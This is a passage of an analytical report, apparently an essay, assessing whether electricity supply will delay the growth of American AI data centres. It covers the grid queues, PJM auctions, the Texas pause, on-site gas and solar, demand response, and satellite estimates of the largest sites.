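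A grid has to meet demand even when supply is tightest, so planners credit each plant with only the capacity they can rely on in those hours. Solar panels get less credit as their number grows, because they all produce at the same time of day and the tightest hours move towards sunset. Four-hour batteries also get less credit once a grid has plenty of them, because the remaining risk is of shortages that last longer than four hours.

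SemiAnalysis expects solar and batteries each to add more than 20 GW of rated capacity a year in the United States, but expects gas to add less than 10 GW a year until 2028. Counting only the capacity that planners can rely on, it puts total additions at about 15 GW a year, rising towards 20 GW or more by 2030. It estimates how much new demand the grid can accept by subtracting peak demand and required reserves from total supply. By this estimate, the margin is already close to zero and turns negative by 2027.

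If data centres could use only the grid, American AI data centres would reach only roughly 50 to 70 GW in 2030, even if AI took all the new supply that data centres get. Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, attributes about half of the growth in American electricity demand to data centres. If they get half of 15 to 20 GW of new supply a year, they gain 30 to 40 GW from 2027 to 2030. That would add to the 20 to 30 GW or so that American AI data centres will need at the end of 2026, if they have half of the world total.

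That is enough to meet EPRI's forecast, but it is only about 2.4 times the present level, while doubling every year would mean 16 times. If AI's power demand keeps doubling, the view is right that the grid would be a continuing bottleneck rather than a one-time delay. Whether this would slow AI depends on how much power developers can get outside the grid.

### How much of the queue is real

Requests to connect to the grid greatly overstate demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, reported more than 225 GW of requests from large users in December 2025 (ERCOT, 2025). By August 2026 the total had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, but Texas has never used much more than 90 GW at once.

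Developers often pursue several sites at once and build wherever they get power and permits first. Some have neither customers nor financing. In September, ERCOT sorted the requests for Batch Zero, its first group study. The shares below are calculated from the results in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Capacity | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Base load", the top tier (conditional) | 204 | 66.4 GW | 13% |
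| "Studied load", the second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW | 26% |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 61% |

A project excluded from the first study may still be real, and some in the top tier may never be built. Phantom requests inflate the queue, but the problem is still serious because the top tier alone equals nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand.

### The shortfall in PJM's auction

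PJM holds auctions to choose which power plants it will pay in advance to be available in a future year. PJM (2026) announced in July that its auction for 2028/29 had left the region 6,831 MW, or about 4%, short of its reliability requirement. The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short. The region as a whole had met the requirement in every earlier auction.

PJM has a strict requirement to hold enough capacity above expected peak demand that shortages occur only about once in ten years. In 2028/29 it will still have a reserve of 14.7%, compared with a target of roughly 20%. A shortfall therefore means a greater risk of blackouts in extreme conditions, not that PJM has no electricity for data centres already connected.

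Gramlich says utilities generally refuse new customers they cannot serve reliably, so a data centre may have to wait years or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when supply is tight. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM asked the federal energy regulator in August to approve a special purchase of extra capacity outside the normal auctions, and that PJM thinks data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038.

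### Where "half of 2026 capacity" comes from

In April 2026, several news outlets reported that half of the American data centres planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. The claim is based on a study by Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that tracks announced projects. The study covered 777 data centres worldwide, each larger than 50 MW and announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only 5 GW was under construction, and large sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline therefore predicted that 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity would not open before the end of the year.

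The original figure was a forecast of late openings, made early in the year, not a count of cancelled projects. Sightline had found only nine cancellations by then, according to Latitude Media (2026). Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States, about 12 GW planned and 5 GW under construction, and other outlets described the forecast as "delayed or cancelled" projects.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace this history and reject the estimate. They say the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction, and that many of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Their own forecast for the end of the year changed over six months by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented space. Knuhtsen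 and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing dataset, but their objection to counting announcements is sound.

Even Sightline's numbers imply rapid growth. If half of the 16 GW slipped, 8 GW would still open in 2026. A record of nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Late openings show that developers promise too much, but they are weak evidence that power has stopped the industry from growing.

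### The Texas pause

Politics can also stop data centres from connecting to the grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the ERCOT grid and told regulators to approve no more until it was complete. Developers had to disclose their finances, owners, expected power and water use, and plans to protect neighbours from noise and other nuisances, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero and stopped letting data centres of 75 MW or more switch on. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to suspend permits for data centres.

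The agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, but as of 28 November no public record or news report showed that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT must report its findings by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them on 17 December.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. High Plains Public Radio's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. If the grid pause ended at the December meeting, it would have lasted four and a half months, too short to matter by the one-year standard, but it could last much longer if it continued until legislators acted.

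However, the pause may not apply to about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's territory, or to sites that rely entirely on their own power plants, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The pause gives developers another reason to build sites that don't use the grid.

### Local moratoria and the November elections

Opposition elsewhere has come mostly from towns and counties. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoria, or temporary freezes on new permits. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider these measures harmless to the industry because they mostly affect places where nobody was about to build. Maine, for example, had less than 5 MW planned.

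The elections of 3 November made opposition to data centers harder to dismiss. Counts differ. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* lists 45 local measures in ten states, while a later count in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) says voters approved 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

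Most of the measures were not outright bans, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says that all ten states voted to ban data centres. The article reports at least six local bans. Other measures limit energy use or require public approval for a project, and one in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

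The number of places that voted is a poor guide to how many gigawatts the votes affect. A developer can often move to the next county. Ohio is a more serious case because it already has more than 250 data centres, and a developer that has to move may lose its place in the queue for power. Opposition could do more damage through state governments, which can block connections across a whole grid, as Texas has shown.

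Electricity bills give the opposition a lasting reason to object. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centres on four American grids paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. Developers could answer this complaint by paying more, since electricity is a small part of their costs.

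### The comparison with China

Anthropic says China brought more than 400 GW of power onto its grid in 2024, while the United States added several dozen gigawatts. Construction permits typically take three to six months in China, but American developers can wait years for federal environmental reviews and local zoning decisions.

The comparison shows that a large country can expand its power supply much faster than the United States does. In that one year, China added eight times the 50 GW that Anthropic wanted for American AI by 2028. Shortages of materials or engineering knowledge therefore don't make the American pace unavoidable, but American officials could not match China's pace without loosening protections that many voters want.

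The comparison is a much weaker guide to who will have more AI computing. Totals like these normally count rated capacity, so they overstate what solar and wind farms supply at peak hours. The new plants also serve factories, homes and transport, and the 400 GW figure does not separate out the power that reached data centres. AI also needs chips, and American export controls restrict China's access to the best ones. CSIS argues that China can partly make up for this by running larger clusters of less efficient chips. If its chips performed half as many operations per joule as American ones, China would need twice the power for the same computation, but it is better placed than the United States to supply that power.

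## The view that electricity will cost months, not years

People who hold this view accept that the grid is slow, but they expect AI developers to pay their way round it. The fullest case comes from Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), which argues as follows:

1. American electricity supply barely grew for decades because demand barely grew. Real prices stayed flat for about twenty years, whereas a country that could not build enough power plants should have seen them rise.
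2. AI data centres in the United States might need 100 GW by 2030, about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. Supply would have to grow by 2 to 3% a year, which last happened around the 1980s.
3. Chips cost about ten times as much as power at a frontier data centre. A company that can afford the chips will therefore pay a large premium to switch them on sooner.
4. That premium can buy gas plants at the site, solar panels with batteries, or a quicker grid connection in return for using less power at peak times.

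Epoch AI concludes that power bottlenecks will add months, not years, to construction times, but it does not calculate how many months. The conclusion depends on how much power each alternative can supply, and how soon.

### What a tripled power price would do

Epoch AI says power would still cost much less than chips even if its price tripled. Tripling the price of electricity raises the total cost of computing by twice electricity's original share of that cost.

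In another model, Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year in total, including the cost of the chips spread over their life. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein that a gigawatt site uses about $1.3 billion of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt hour. The next table combines these figures and repeats the calculation at half the electricity price. It assumes a constant draw of 1 GW and a total annual cost of $8.5 billion before the increase.

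| | Electricity at 7.5 cents | Electricity at 15 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Annual electricity bill | $0.66 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Share of total cost | 8% | 15% |
| Rise in total cost if the price triples | 15% | 31% |
| Computation lost on a fixed budget | 13% | 24% |
| Equivalent delay, if compute grows fivefold a year | 1 month | 2 months |

The lower price fits Epoch AI's ratio better, because at 15 cents everything else at the site costs only about 5.5 times as much as the electricity. Even at 15 cents, the increase would delay a developer with a fixed budget by only about two months.

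Building a power plant is also affordable. A plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT power typically costs about $5 billion, according to the SemiAnalysis study *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026). That is $500 million a year over ten years, before interest and fuel. An earlier study from the same firm, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), estimates that an AI cloud company earns $10 to 12 billion a year from each gigawatt. Opening a gigawatt site six months early would therefore bring in $5 to 6 billion, enough to pay for the whole plant.

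Holbrook and colleagues use a much higher revenue figure, $100 billion a year per gigawatt, for companies that sell access to their own models. At that rate, the plant pays for itself in under three weeks. The figure can be right only for the most profitable capacity, because if all 30 GW of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 earned as much, AI companies would take in $3 trillion a year.

Cost is therefore a weak objection to the "months" view. A stronger objection is that paying a premium moves one buyer up the queue but doesn't shorten the queue unless manufacturers respond by producing more.

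### Gas plants at the data centre

On-site gas generation can be quick to install because the machines are small. To start its Colossus site in Memphis, xAI rented 16 MW turbines that ordinary trucks could deliver. Many developers use such plants as "bridge power" until a grid connection is ready, then keep them as backup. The following table gives estimates by Pandey and colleagues from December 2025.

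| Equipment | Cost per kW | Wait for delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger models |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | – | Weeks |
| Large combined-cycle plants | – | Until 2028 or later | 24–30 months |

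A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, so it is 50 to 80% more efficient than a gas turbine alone. Utilities prefer these plants because they save fuel, but an AI developer may choose a less efficient machine that arrives a year or two earlier.

Epoch AI reports that GE Vernova intends to make 20 GW of gas turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, and that Siemens Energy plans 22 GW a year until 2027 and more than 30 GW from 2028. The two companies would then make about 246 GW from 2026 to 2030, not counting Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the third large maker. About 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's come from the United States. If their turbines are split the same way, the country would get about 72 GW. Grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak times, so data centers and all other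 users would share about 57 GW.

Much of this output already has buyers. In late 2025 GE Vernova had orders stretching into 2028, and said that only a small portion were for data centres and AI. By September 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues, the earliest free delivery slots for turbines were after 2030. A developer who orders one now will probably not get it this decade without buying someone else's place in the queue. In one such resale, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. That premium is small compared with the cost of an AI data centre, but resales don't increase the total supply of turbines.

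Turbine makers have reasons not to expand faster. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, just before orders collapsed, and both GE and Siemens fell below 10 GW a year at their low points between 2017 and 2022. Four Western companies make most of the blades, which need special alloys and very precise machining. Those companies also supply aircraft engines and could suffer badly if they built new factories for an AI boom that ended.

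Production of piston engines has more room to grow because they run cooler and need fewer exotic metals. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines used at several AI sites, expects to raise its annual capacity from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data-centre orders of several hundred megawatts each, up from 12 a year earlier. High demand has brought new supply to this part of the market, as the "months" view predicts.

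### How much developers have ordered, and how much is running

SemiAnalysis tracks 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres. Customers placed about 20 GW of those orders in the second quarter of 2026 alone. However, Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States at the end of the year.

These figures are not directly comparable, because an off-grid site needs more generating capacity than its computers draw. In Shackelford County, Texas, for example, the power company VoltaGrid is supplying 2.3 GW of engines for a campus with 1.4 GW of IT capacity, which OpenAI will use. Most of the extra capacity is for cooling on hot days, and the rest is backup for engines that fail or need maintenance. At the same ratio, 75 GW of equipment would support about 46 GW of IT capacity, roughly 15 times what will be running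 at the end of 2026.

Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site capacity to at least double each year for several years. Four doublings would take it from 3 GW to 48 GW by the end of 2030, which is about what existing orders could support. SemiAnalysis says it excludes speculative announcements, but also reports that some turbine buyers have no site for them and that some firm orders are for failed projects.

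### Permits, pipelines and fuel prices

Air permits can delay a plant even after the equipment arrives. Under federal rules, a plant usually faces a full review if it could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year of continuous running. With good pollution controls, a gas plant might emit 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt hour. At that rate, a plant of about 259 MW would reach the threshold, and a 1 GW plant would emit almost four times as much. The threshold is far lower in areas with poor air quality, at 25 tons for nitrogen oxides in Dallas and Houston.

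Developers therefore choose their jurisdictions carefully. For its second Memphis data centre, xAI put the power plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the plant's turbines run for up to a year without an air permit as "temporary" equipment, then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico had much more trouble getting permits. The developer first proposed two separate gas plants and promised to keep each one's emissions just under the 250-ton threshold. State officials objected that nobody could enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developer lowered the limits, but the plan drew more than 7,000 public comments. In April 2026 the developer switched to fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. The new design would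 emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Even so, the state's supreme court halted the permit proceedings in August and refused in September to let them resume.

Project Jupiter also lacks a pipeline. The pipeline's builder was due to begin service on 15 August 2026 but had not secured approval for a route by then, and has since proposed 1 February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and enough for the full 2.45 GW of generation in mid-2028. On that forecast, the first gas would arrive eight or nine months late, and some of the site could wait much longer. Pipelines are easier to build in Texas, where a developer whose line stays within the state deals mainly with one state agency.

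Fuel prices matter less than pipelines. A small turbine burns roughly 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt hour, so each extra dollar per million Btu adds about $90 million a year to the cost of running a one-gigawatt data centre. Even a $10 rise would add only about a tenth to the data centre's annual cost of $8.5 billion. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a prolonged closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the war in Iran could slow data-centre expansion but would probably not derail it.

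National gas supply may become a larger concern. One Texas campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, the plants now on order would burn about 11 billion cubic feet a day with their data centres running at full capacity, or roughly a tenth of American production. Producers could probably raise output by that much over several years, but other gas users would pay higher prices.

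Off-grid plants must also handle sudden changes in demand. At xAI's first Memphis site, the chips' power draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. A large grid absorbs such swings more easily because thousands of heavy spinning generators are connected to it.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power avoids air permits, pipelines and the wait for turbines. American companies installed about 40 GW of panels in 2024, and five years at that rate would add 200 GW. Epoch AI divides this by five to get 40 GW of usable supply, but doesn't show how it arrived at that factor.

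The reduction is reasonable because a panel reaches its rated output only in strong sunlight. Over a year, including nights, winters and cloudy days, panels commonly average a fifth to a quarter of their rating. At one-fifth, 200 GW of panels produce about 350 terawatt hours a year, as much as a 40 GW plant running continuously.

Batteries must then move much of that energy from day to night. Epoch AI thinks the United States could have 100 GW of batteries by 2030 if it keeps adding 20 GW a year. If each could run at full power for four hours, they would store 400 GWh, enough to supply 40 GW for ten hours. That covers a short summer night but not a winter night or a cloudy week, so an off-grid site would still need to run gas generators or switch off some chips.

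Solar power also needs a lot of land. A gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometres, and a constant 1 GW supply would need about five gigawatts of panels. These would cover about 150 square kilometres, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The American Southwest has enough sunny land for many such sites. Epoch AI describes a proposal to build separate solar networks there for data centres of 100 MW to 1 GW, with some gas as backup. Its proponents estimate that these networks could supply more than 1,000 GW in total and that each site would take about two years to build.

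The working examples are much smaller. In Sparks, Nevada, the developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a data centre since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and second-hand electric-car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate the site would be without power for about 70 hours a year, compared with about 6 on the average American grid. Many training runs could tolerate this, since they already restart after chip failures. But 12 MW of panels would support only about 2.4 MW of constant demand, so the project is weak evidence of how the design would work at a gigawatt.

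### Cutting demand for a few hours a year

Demand response relies on existing power plants. Utilities build enough of them to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and many stand idle the rest of the time. A data centre that can use less power during those few peak hours may not need new plants built for it.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much demand the American grid could accept on these terms. It used hourly records from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together account for 95% of the country's peak demand.

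1. For each area they found the highest summer peak and the highest winter peak on record, and assumed that the grid could meet demand up to those levels.
2. They added a constant new load to every hour.
3. Wherever the total exceeded the seasonal peak, they assumed that the new users would cut their demand by the excess.
4. They adjusted the size of the new load until the average cut over the nine years reached a chosen share of the energy it could have used.

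In symbols, the share cut in one year is

c = Σ max(0, L + N − P) / (8,760 × N)

where L is existing demand in each hour, N the new load and P the seasonal peak. When c is 0.25%, the loads add up to 76 GW nationally, including 13.3 GW in PJM and 6.5 GW in Texas. At 1% the total is 126 GW.

A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours a year of complete shutdown, but the new users would rarely have to stop altogether. They would reduce demand in about 85 hours a year, by roughly a quarter on average, in events lasting an average of 1.7 hours. Over ten years they would lose the equivalent of nine days' operation. A data centre that accepted these cuts to open even a month earlier would gain more operating time than it lost.

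The 76 GW figure may be too high because the study leaves out transmission limits. A region may have spare power plants but no line that can carry their output to a particular data centre. The study also leaves out how quickly plants can change their output, and it assumes that shortages occur when demand is highest, which is less true of grids with a lot of solar power. Norris and colleagues warn that their results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the system can take. They also note that the total could be too low, chiefly because utilities keep reserves above past peaks.

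Those reserves are now shrinking. PJM's expected shortfall for 2028/29 suggests that new data centres there might face more cuts than the historical record implies.

Several operators have tried demand response on a smaller scale. Google has postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the American Southeast, Europe and Taiwan, and has since agreed to cut demand when needed in Indiana and Tennessee. The Texas grid operator could turn down more than 750 MW of load, mostly from cryptocurrency mining, and one miner at times cut its use by 95%. Mining is easier to interrupt than a chatbot, whose users expect an immediate answer. AI companies can more readily pause training, or use backup generators to keep serving users.

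By May 2026 Texas regulators had approved two binding agreements in which a data centre takes power from a neighbouring plant but must reduce its use or switch to backup when the grid is short of power. The plant then has 30 minutes to return its full output to the grid. One agreement pairs a 760 MW data centre with a 1,099 MW gas plant. Agreement may be harder to reach elsewhere. Technology companies opposed a PJM plan that would have made cuts compulsory if too few data centres volunteered. Epoch AI itself cautions that nobody knows how demand response would work at close to 100 GW.

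### One training run across many sites

Even if the country has enough power, a developer may struggle to get several gigawatts in one place. Training across many sites would let it use smaller amounts wherever they are available. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* presents a design for a 10 GW training run to test whether the sites could exchange data fast enough. Epoch first describes the plan as using a dozen sites, but the detailed version uses 23, all near gas plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre connects the sites.

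The sites divide the training text among themselves:

1. Every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of text.
2. It calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to improve the model.
3. The sites send their gradients round the ring and combine them.
4. Each site makes the same adjustments to its copy, and the next batch begins.

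Only the gradients have to travel between sites during each step. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, so at 16 bits each the gradient comes to about 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10^15 bits). Epoch AI assumes links that carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Sending the gradient then takes about 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel round the ring.

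Processing each batch takes about 4.8 seconds, so the exchange adds less than 5% even if the chips sit idle during it. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The run would reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens per batch, a figure extrapolated from smaller models. DeepSeek trained its v3 model with at most 63 million. With batches of that size, the run would need 17 times as many steps, each lasting about 0.27 seconds. Exchanging gradients would then add nearly 80% to the training time. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would still add about 9%.

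Nvidia has tested the approach by training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart. The public internet is far too slow for this method. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sending Epoch AI's gradient once would take more than 200 days. Other methods send much less data, but Epoch AI still doubts that projects using the public internet will match the leading developers' computing power this decade.

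Companies still prefer large single sites, which are simpler to run and need permits in only one place. Epoch AI expects them to spread a training run widely only at scales above about 10 GW. When it published the design in October 2025, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Developers have since exceeded that at several sites, including the one in Shackelford County, so splitting training runs is less urgent.

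### Whether the capacities add up

Epoch AI adds tens of gigawatts each from gas, solar and demand response and finds that they could meet a demand of 100 GW. Some of these sources overlap:

- Turbine makers' output includes machines for utilities, so forecasts of grid supply already count some of it.
- The idle plants in the design for a 10 GW training run are part of the spare capacity behind the Duke estimate.
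- A data centre may meet its demand-response obligation by switching to its own generators, in which case the same generators should not count twice.
- On-site plants built as bridge power add little once the grid connection arrives and they become backup.

A rough calculation can avoid the worst double counting. It starts with 25 GW for American AI data centres at the end of 2026, the midpoint of the earlier 20 to 30 GW range. Grid power alone could bring them to about 60 GW at the end of 2030. The on-site equipment now on order would add about 50 GW, including power for cooling, if all of it goes to American sites and keeps running. The last row of the table also includes half of the Duke estimate, to allow for overlaps and missing transmission lines.

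| Power sources in 2030 | Total | Multiple of 2026 level | Lag in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 60 GW | 2.4 | 14 months |
| Grid and on-site plants now on order | 110 GW | 4.4 | 10 months |
| The same, with 38 GW of demand response | 148 GW | 5.9 | 7 months |

The lag is relative to a path on which power doubles every year, reaching 400 GW, and training compute grows fivefold. The estimate assumes that the largest training runs keep the same share of total power and that chips improve as before. More orders for engines and fuel cells could shorten the lag, while cancelled projects, permit disputes and late pipelines would lengthen it.

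On these assumptions, on-site plants would cut the delay from more than a year to less than a year. They would also provide the 100 GW that Epoch AI set out to supply. But that would not be enough for AI's power use to keep doubling, so the delay would grow by two to three months each year and pass one year around the end of 2031.

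## What has been built since 2024, and which limit is holding it back

So far, a shortage of electricity has left some finished data centres idle, but it has not stopped the largest ones from getting bigger. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Most of the largest sites have opened later than expected, usually by a few months.

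### Measuring a data centre from outside

Companies seldom publish how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers work it out:

1. They look in satellite images for cooling units outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.
2. They count the cooling units and fans and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. For one Google building in Omaha, with seven cooling towers, this gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.
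3. They divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power, then multiply by 1.2 or 1.4 to get facility power.
4. If they know how many chips a site has, they calculate IT power from the chips instead, which is more reliable.

They normally estimate the opening date as 150 days after the roof is finished, but they wait for more evidence if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

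Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 MW could have 750 MW or 1,300 MW. It expects its opening dates to be within six months of the true date equally often. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. The researchers first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for its size, because they had mistaken its dry coolers for evaporative towers.

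The method also detects a shortage of power more easily than a shortage of chips, because a missing power plant is visible from above, while a finished building looks much the same with or without chips. In April 2026, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, implied that only 200 MW was running there. The researchers had expected 600 MW by April 1, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

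By late November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. If the other sites use the same amount of power per unit of computing, the world total is about 44 GW of facility power, near the low end of the 40 to 60 GW range calculated earlier from chip sales.

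### The record for a single site

The next table lists the sites that have held the record for IT power. It also gives their computing capacity, which depends on the chips as well as the power.

| Date | Site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 278 MW | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 398 MW | 300,000 |
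| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |

The last two rows are less certain than the others. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases the October figure on a rule of thumb about construction times, and the latest satellite image it lists is from June. Colossus 2 still had 946 MW in early November. The later increase of 300 MW is about half of the expansion Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projected for February 2027. The next largest sites after these two are Abilene with 824 MW, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio with 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta with 636 MW.

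The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, about every seven months, Epoch AI reported in June 2026. That figure counted Prometheus as setting the record in February and again in May, but both records have since been dropped because later evidence showed that several of its buildings were not yet running. Even without them, the record has still doubled every 6.9 months, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1,475,000 at Colossus 2 now.

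Neither electricity nor chip supply has therefore stopped the largest sites from growing quickly, but a shortage of power may still have slowed them.

### Five sites that should have passed a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five American sites likely to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026, with a month for each. The table below compares those months with the latest estimates. Facility power is calculated as 1.2 times IT power for Amazon's site and 1.4 times for Colossus 2, Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta. Prometheus has a range because Meta owns some of its buildings and rents others.

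| Site | Forecast | Passed 1 GW | Facility power | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,092 MW in March | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 1,324 MW in June | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | Not by late November | 890 MW | At least 8 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Projected for January to July 2027 | 565–659 MW in August | 8 to 14 months |
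| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 1,154 MW in November | 4 months |

Three of the five sites passed the mark in 2026, each two to four months late. Those delays are smaller than the likely error in any one date, but if the errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all five sites would appear late only 1 time in 32. The delay is probably real, or else the original forecast was systematically too optimistic.

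Fairwater Atlanta may be smaller than expected rather than late. Its capacity roughly doubled in June, three months later than forecast, but still fell short of a gigawatt. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus comes from a narrower definition. In April Epoch AI stopped counting five ordinary data centres and a tent that Meta did not use for AI, which cut the site's planned computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

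The date for Abilene is also somewhat uncertain. In April, the researchers moved their opening date for its last two buildings from July to November, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now counts the full 824 MW as operational from 1 November. The facility power in the table agrees well with a separate estimate of 1,176 MW, or 147 MW for each of Abilene's eight buildings.

### Where power caused the delay

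Meta's Prometheus site is the clearest case of buildings having to wait for electricity. Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents to save construction time, and planned gas plants nearby to power them. By the end of August, twelve tents at the northern end of the site looked complete, but none had a working connection to its power plant. Drone video on 19 August showed no turbines running at the plant meant to supply the first six tents, only three small diesel generators.

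At the southern end, infrared video showed heat rising from the roof vents of four of the six tents. About 69% of the adjacent plant's turbine capacity was running, which is consistent with four tents being in use.

In late August, Meta's Prometheus site had 471 MW of IT power in operation and roughly another 359 MW in tents without electricity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* expected both gas plants to be fully running by 30 November, which would power about 205 MW of the capacity in those tents. The last six tents, with the other 154 MW or so, may have to wait until July 2028 for a third plant, nearly two years after they looked finished.

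This is good evidence for the view that electricity binds, even at a site with its own generation.

Colossus 2 supports the rival view that paying for on-site power can keep the delay to months. Workers began clearing land at the end of February 2025, and the site passed a gigawatt of facility power in June 2026. That took less than 16 months, compared with the 12 planned by its owner, xAI (now SpaceXAI). Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 1.3 GW of generating capacity for Colossus 2, close to the 1.324 GW of facility power calculated for June.

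The other delays have no established cause. At New Carlisle, some backup generators were still incomplete in February, which could reflect late deliveries or ordinary construction. Across these five sites, electricity caused one serious delay and may have contributed to the shorter ones. Only the delays at Prometheus and possibly Fairwater Atlanta approach the one-year standard, and the owners of both had other large sites. Meta, for example, has been adding smaller data centres in several states.

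### Whether the record is about to slow down

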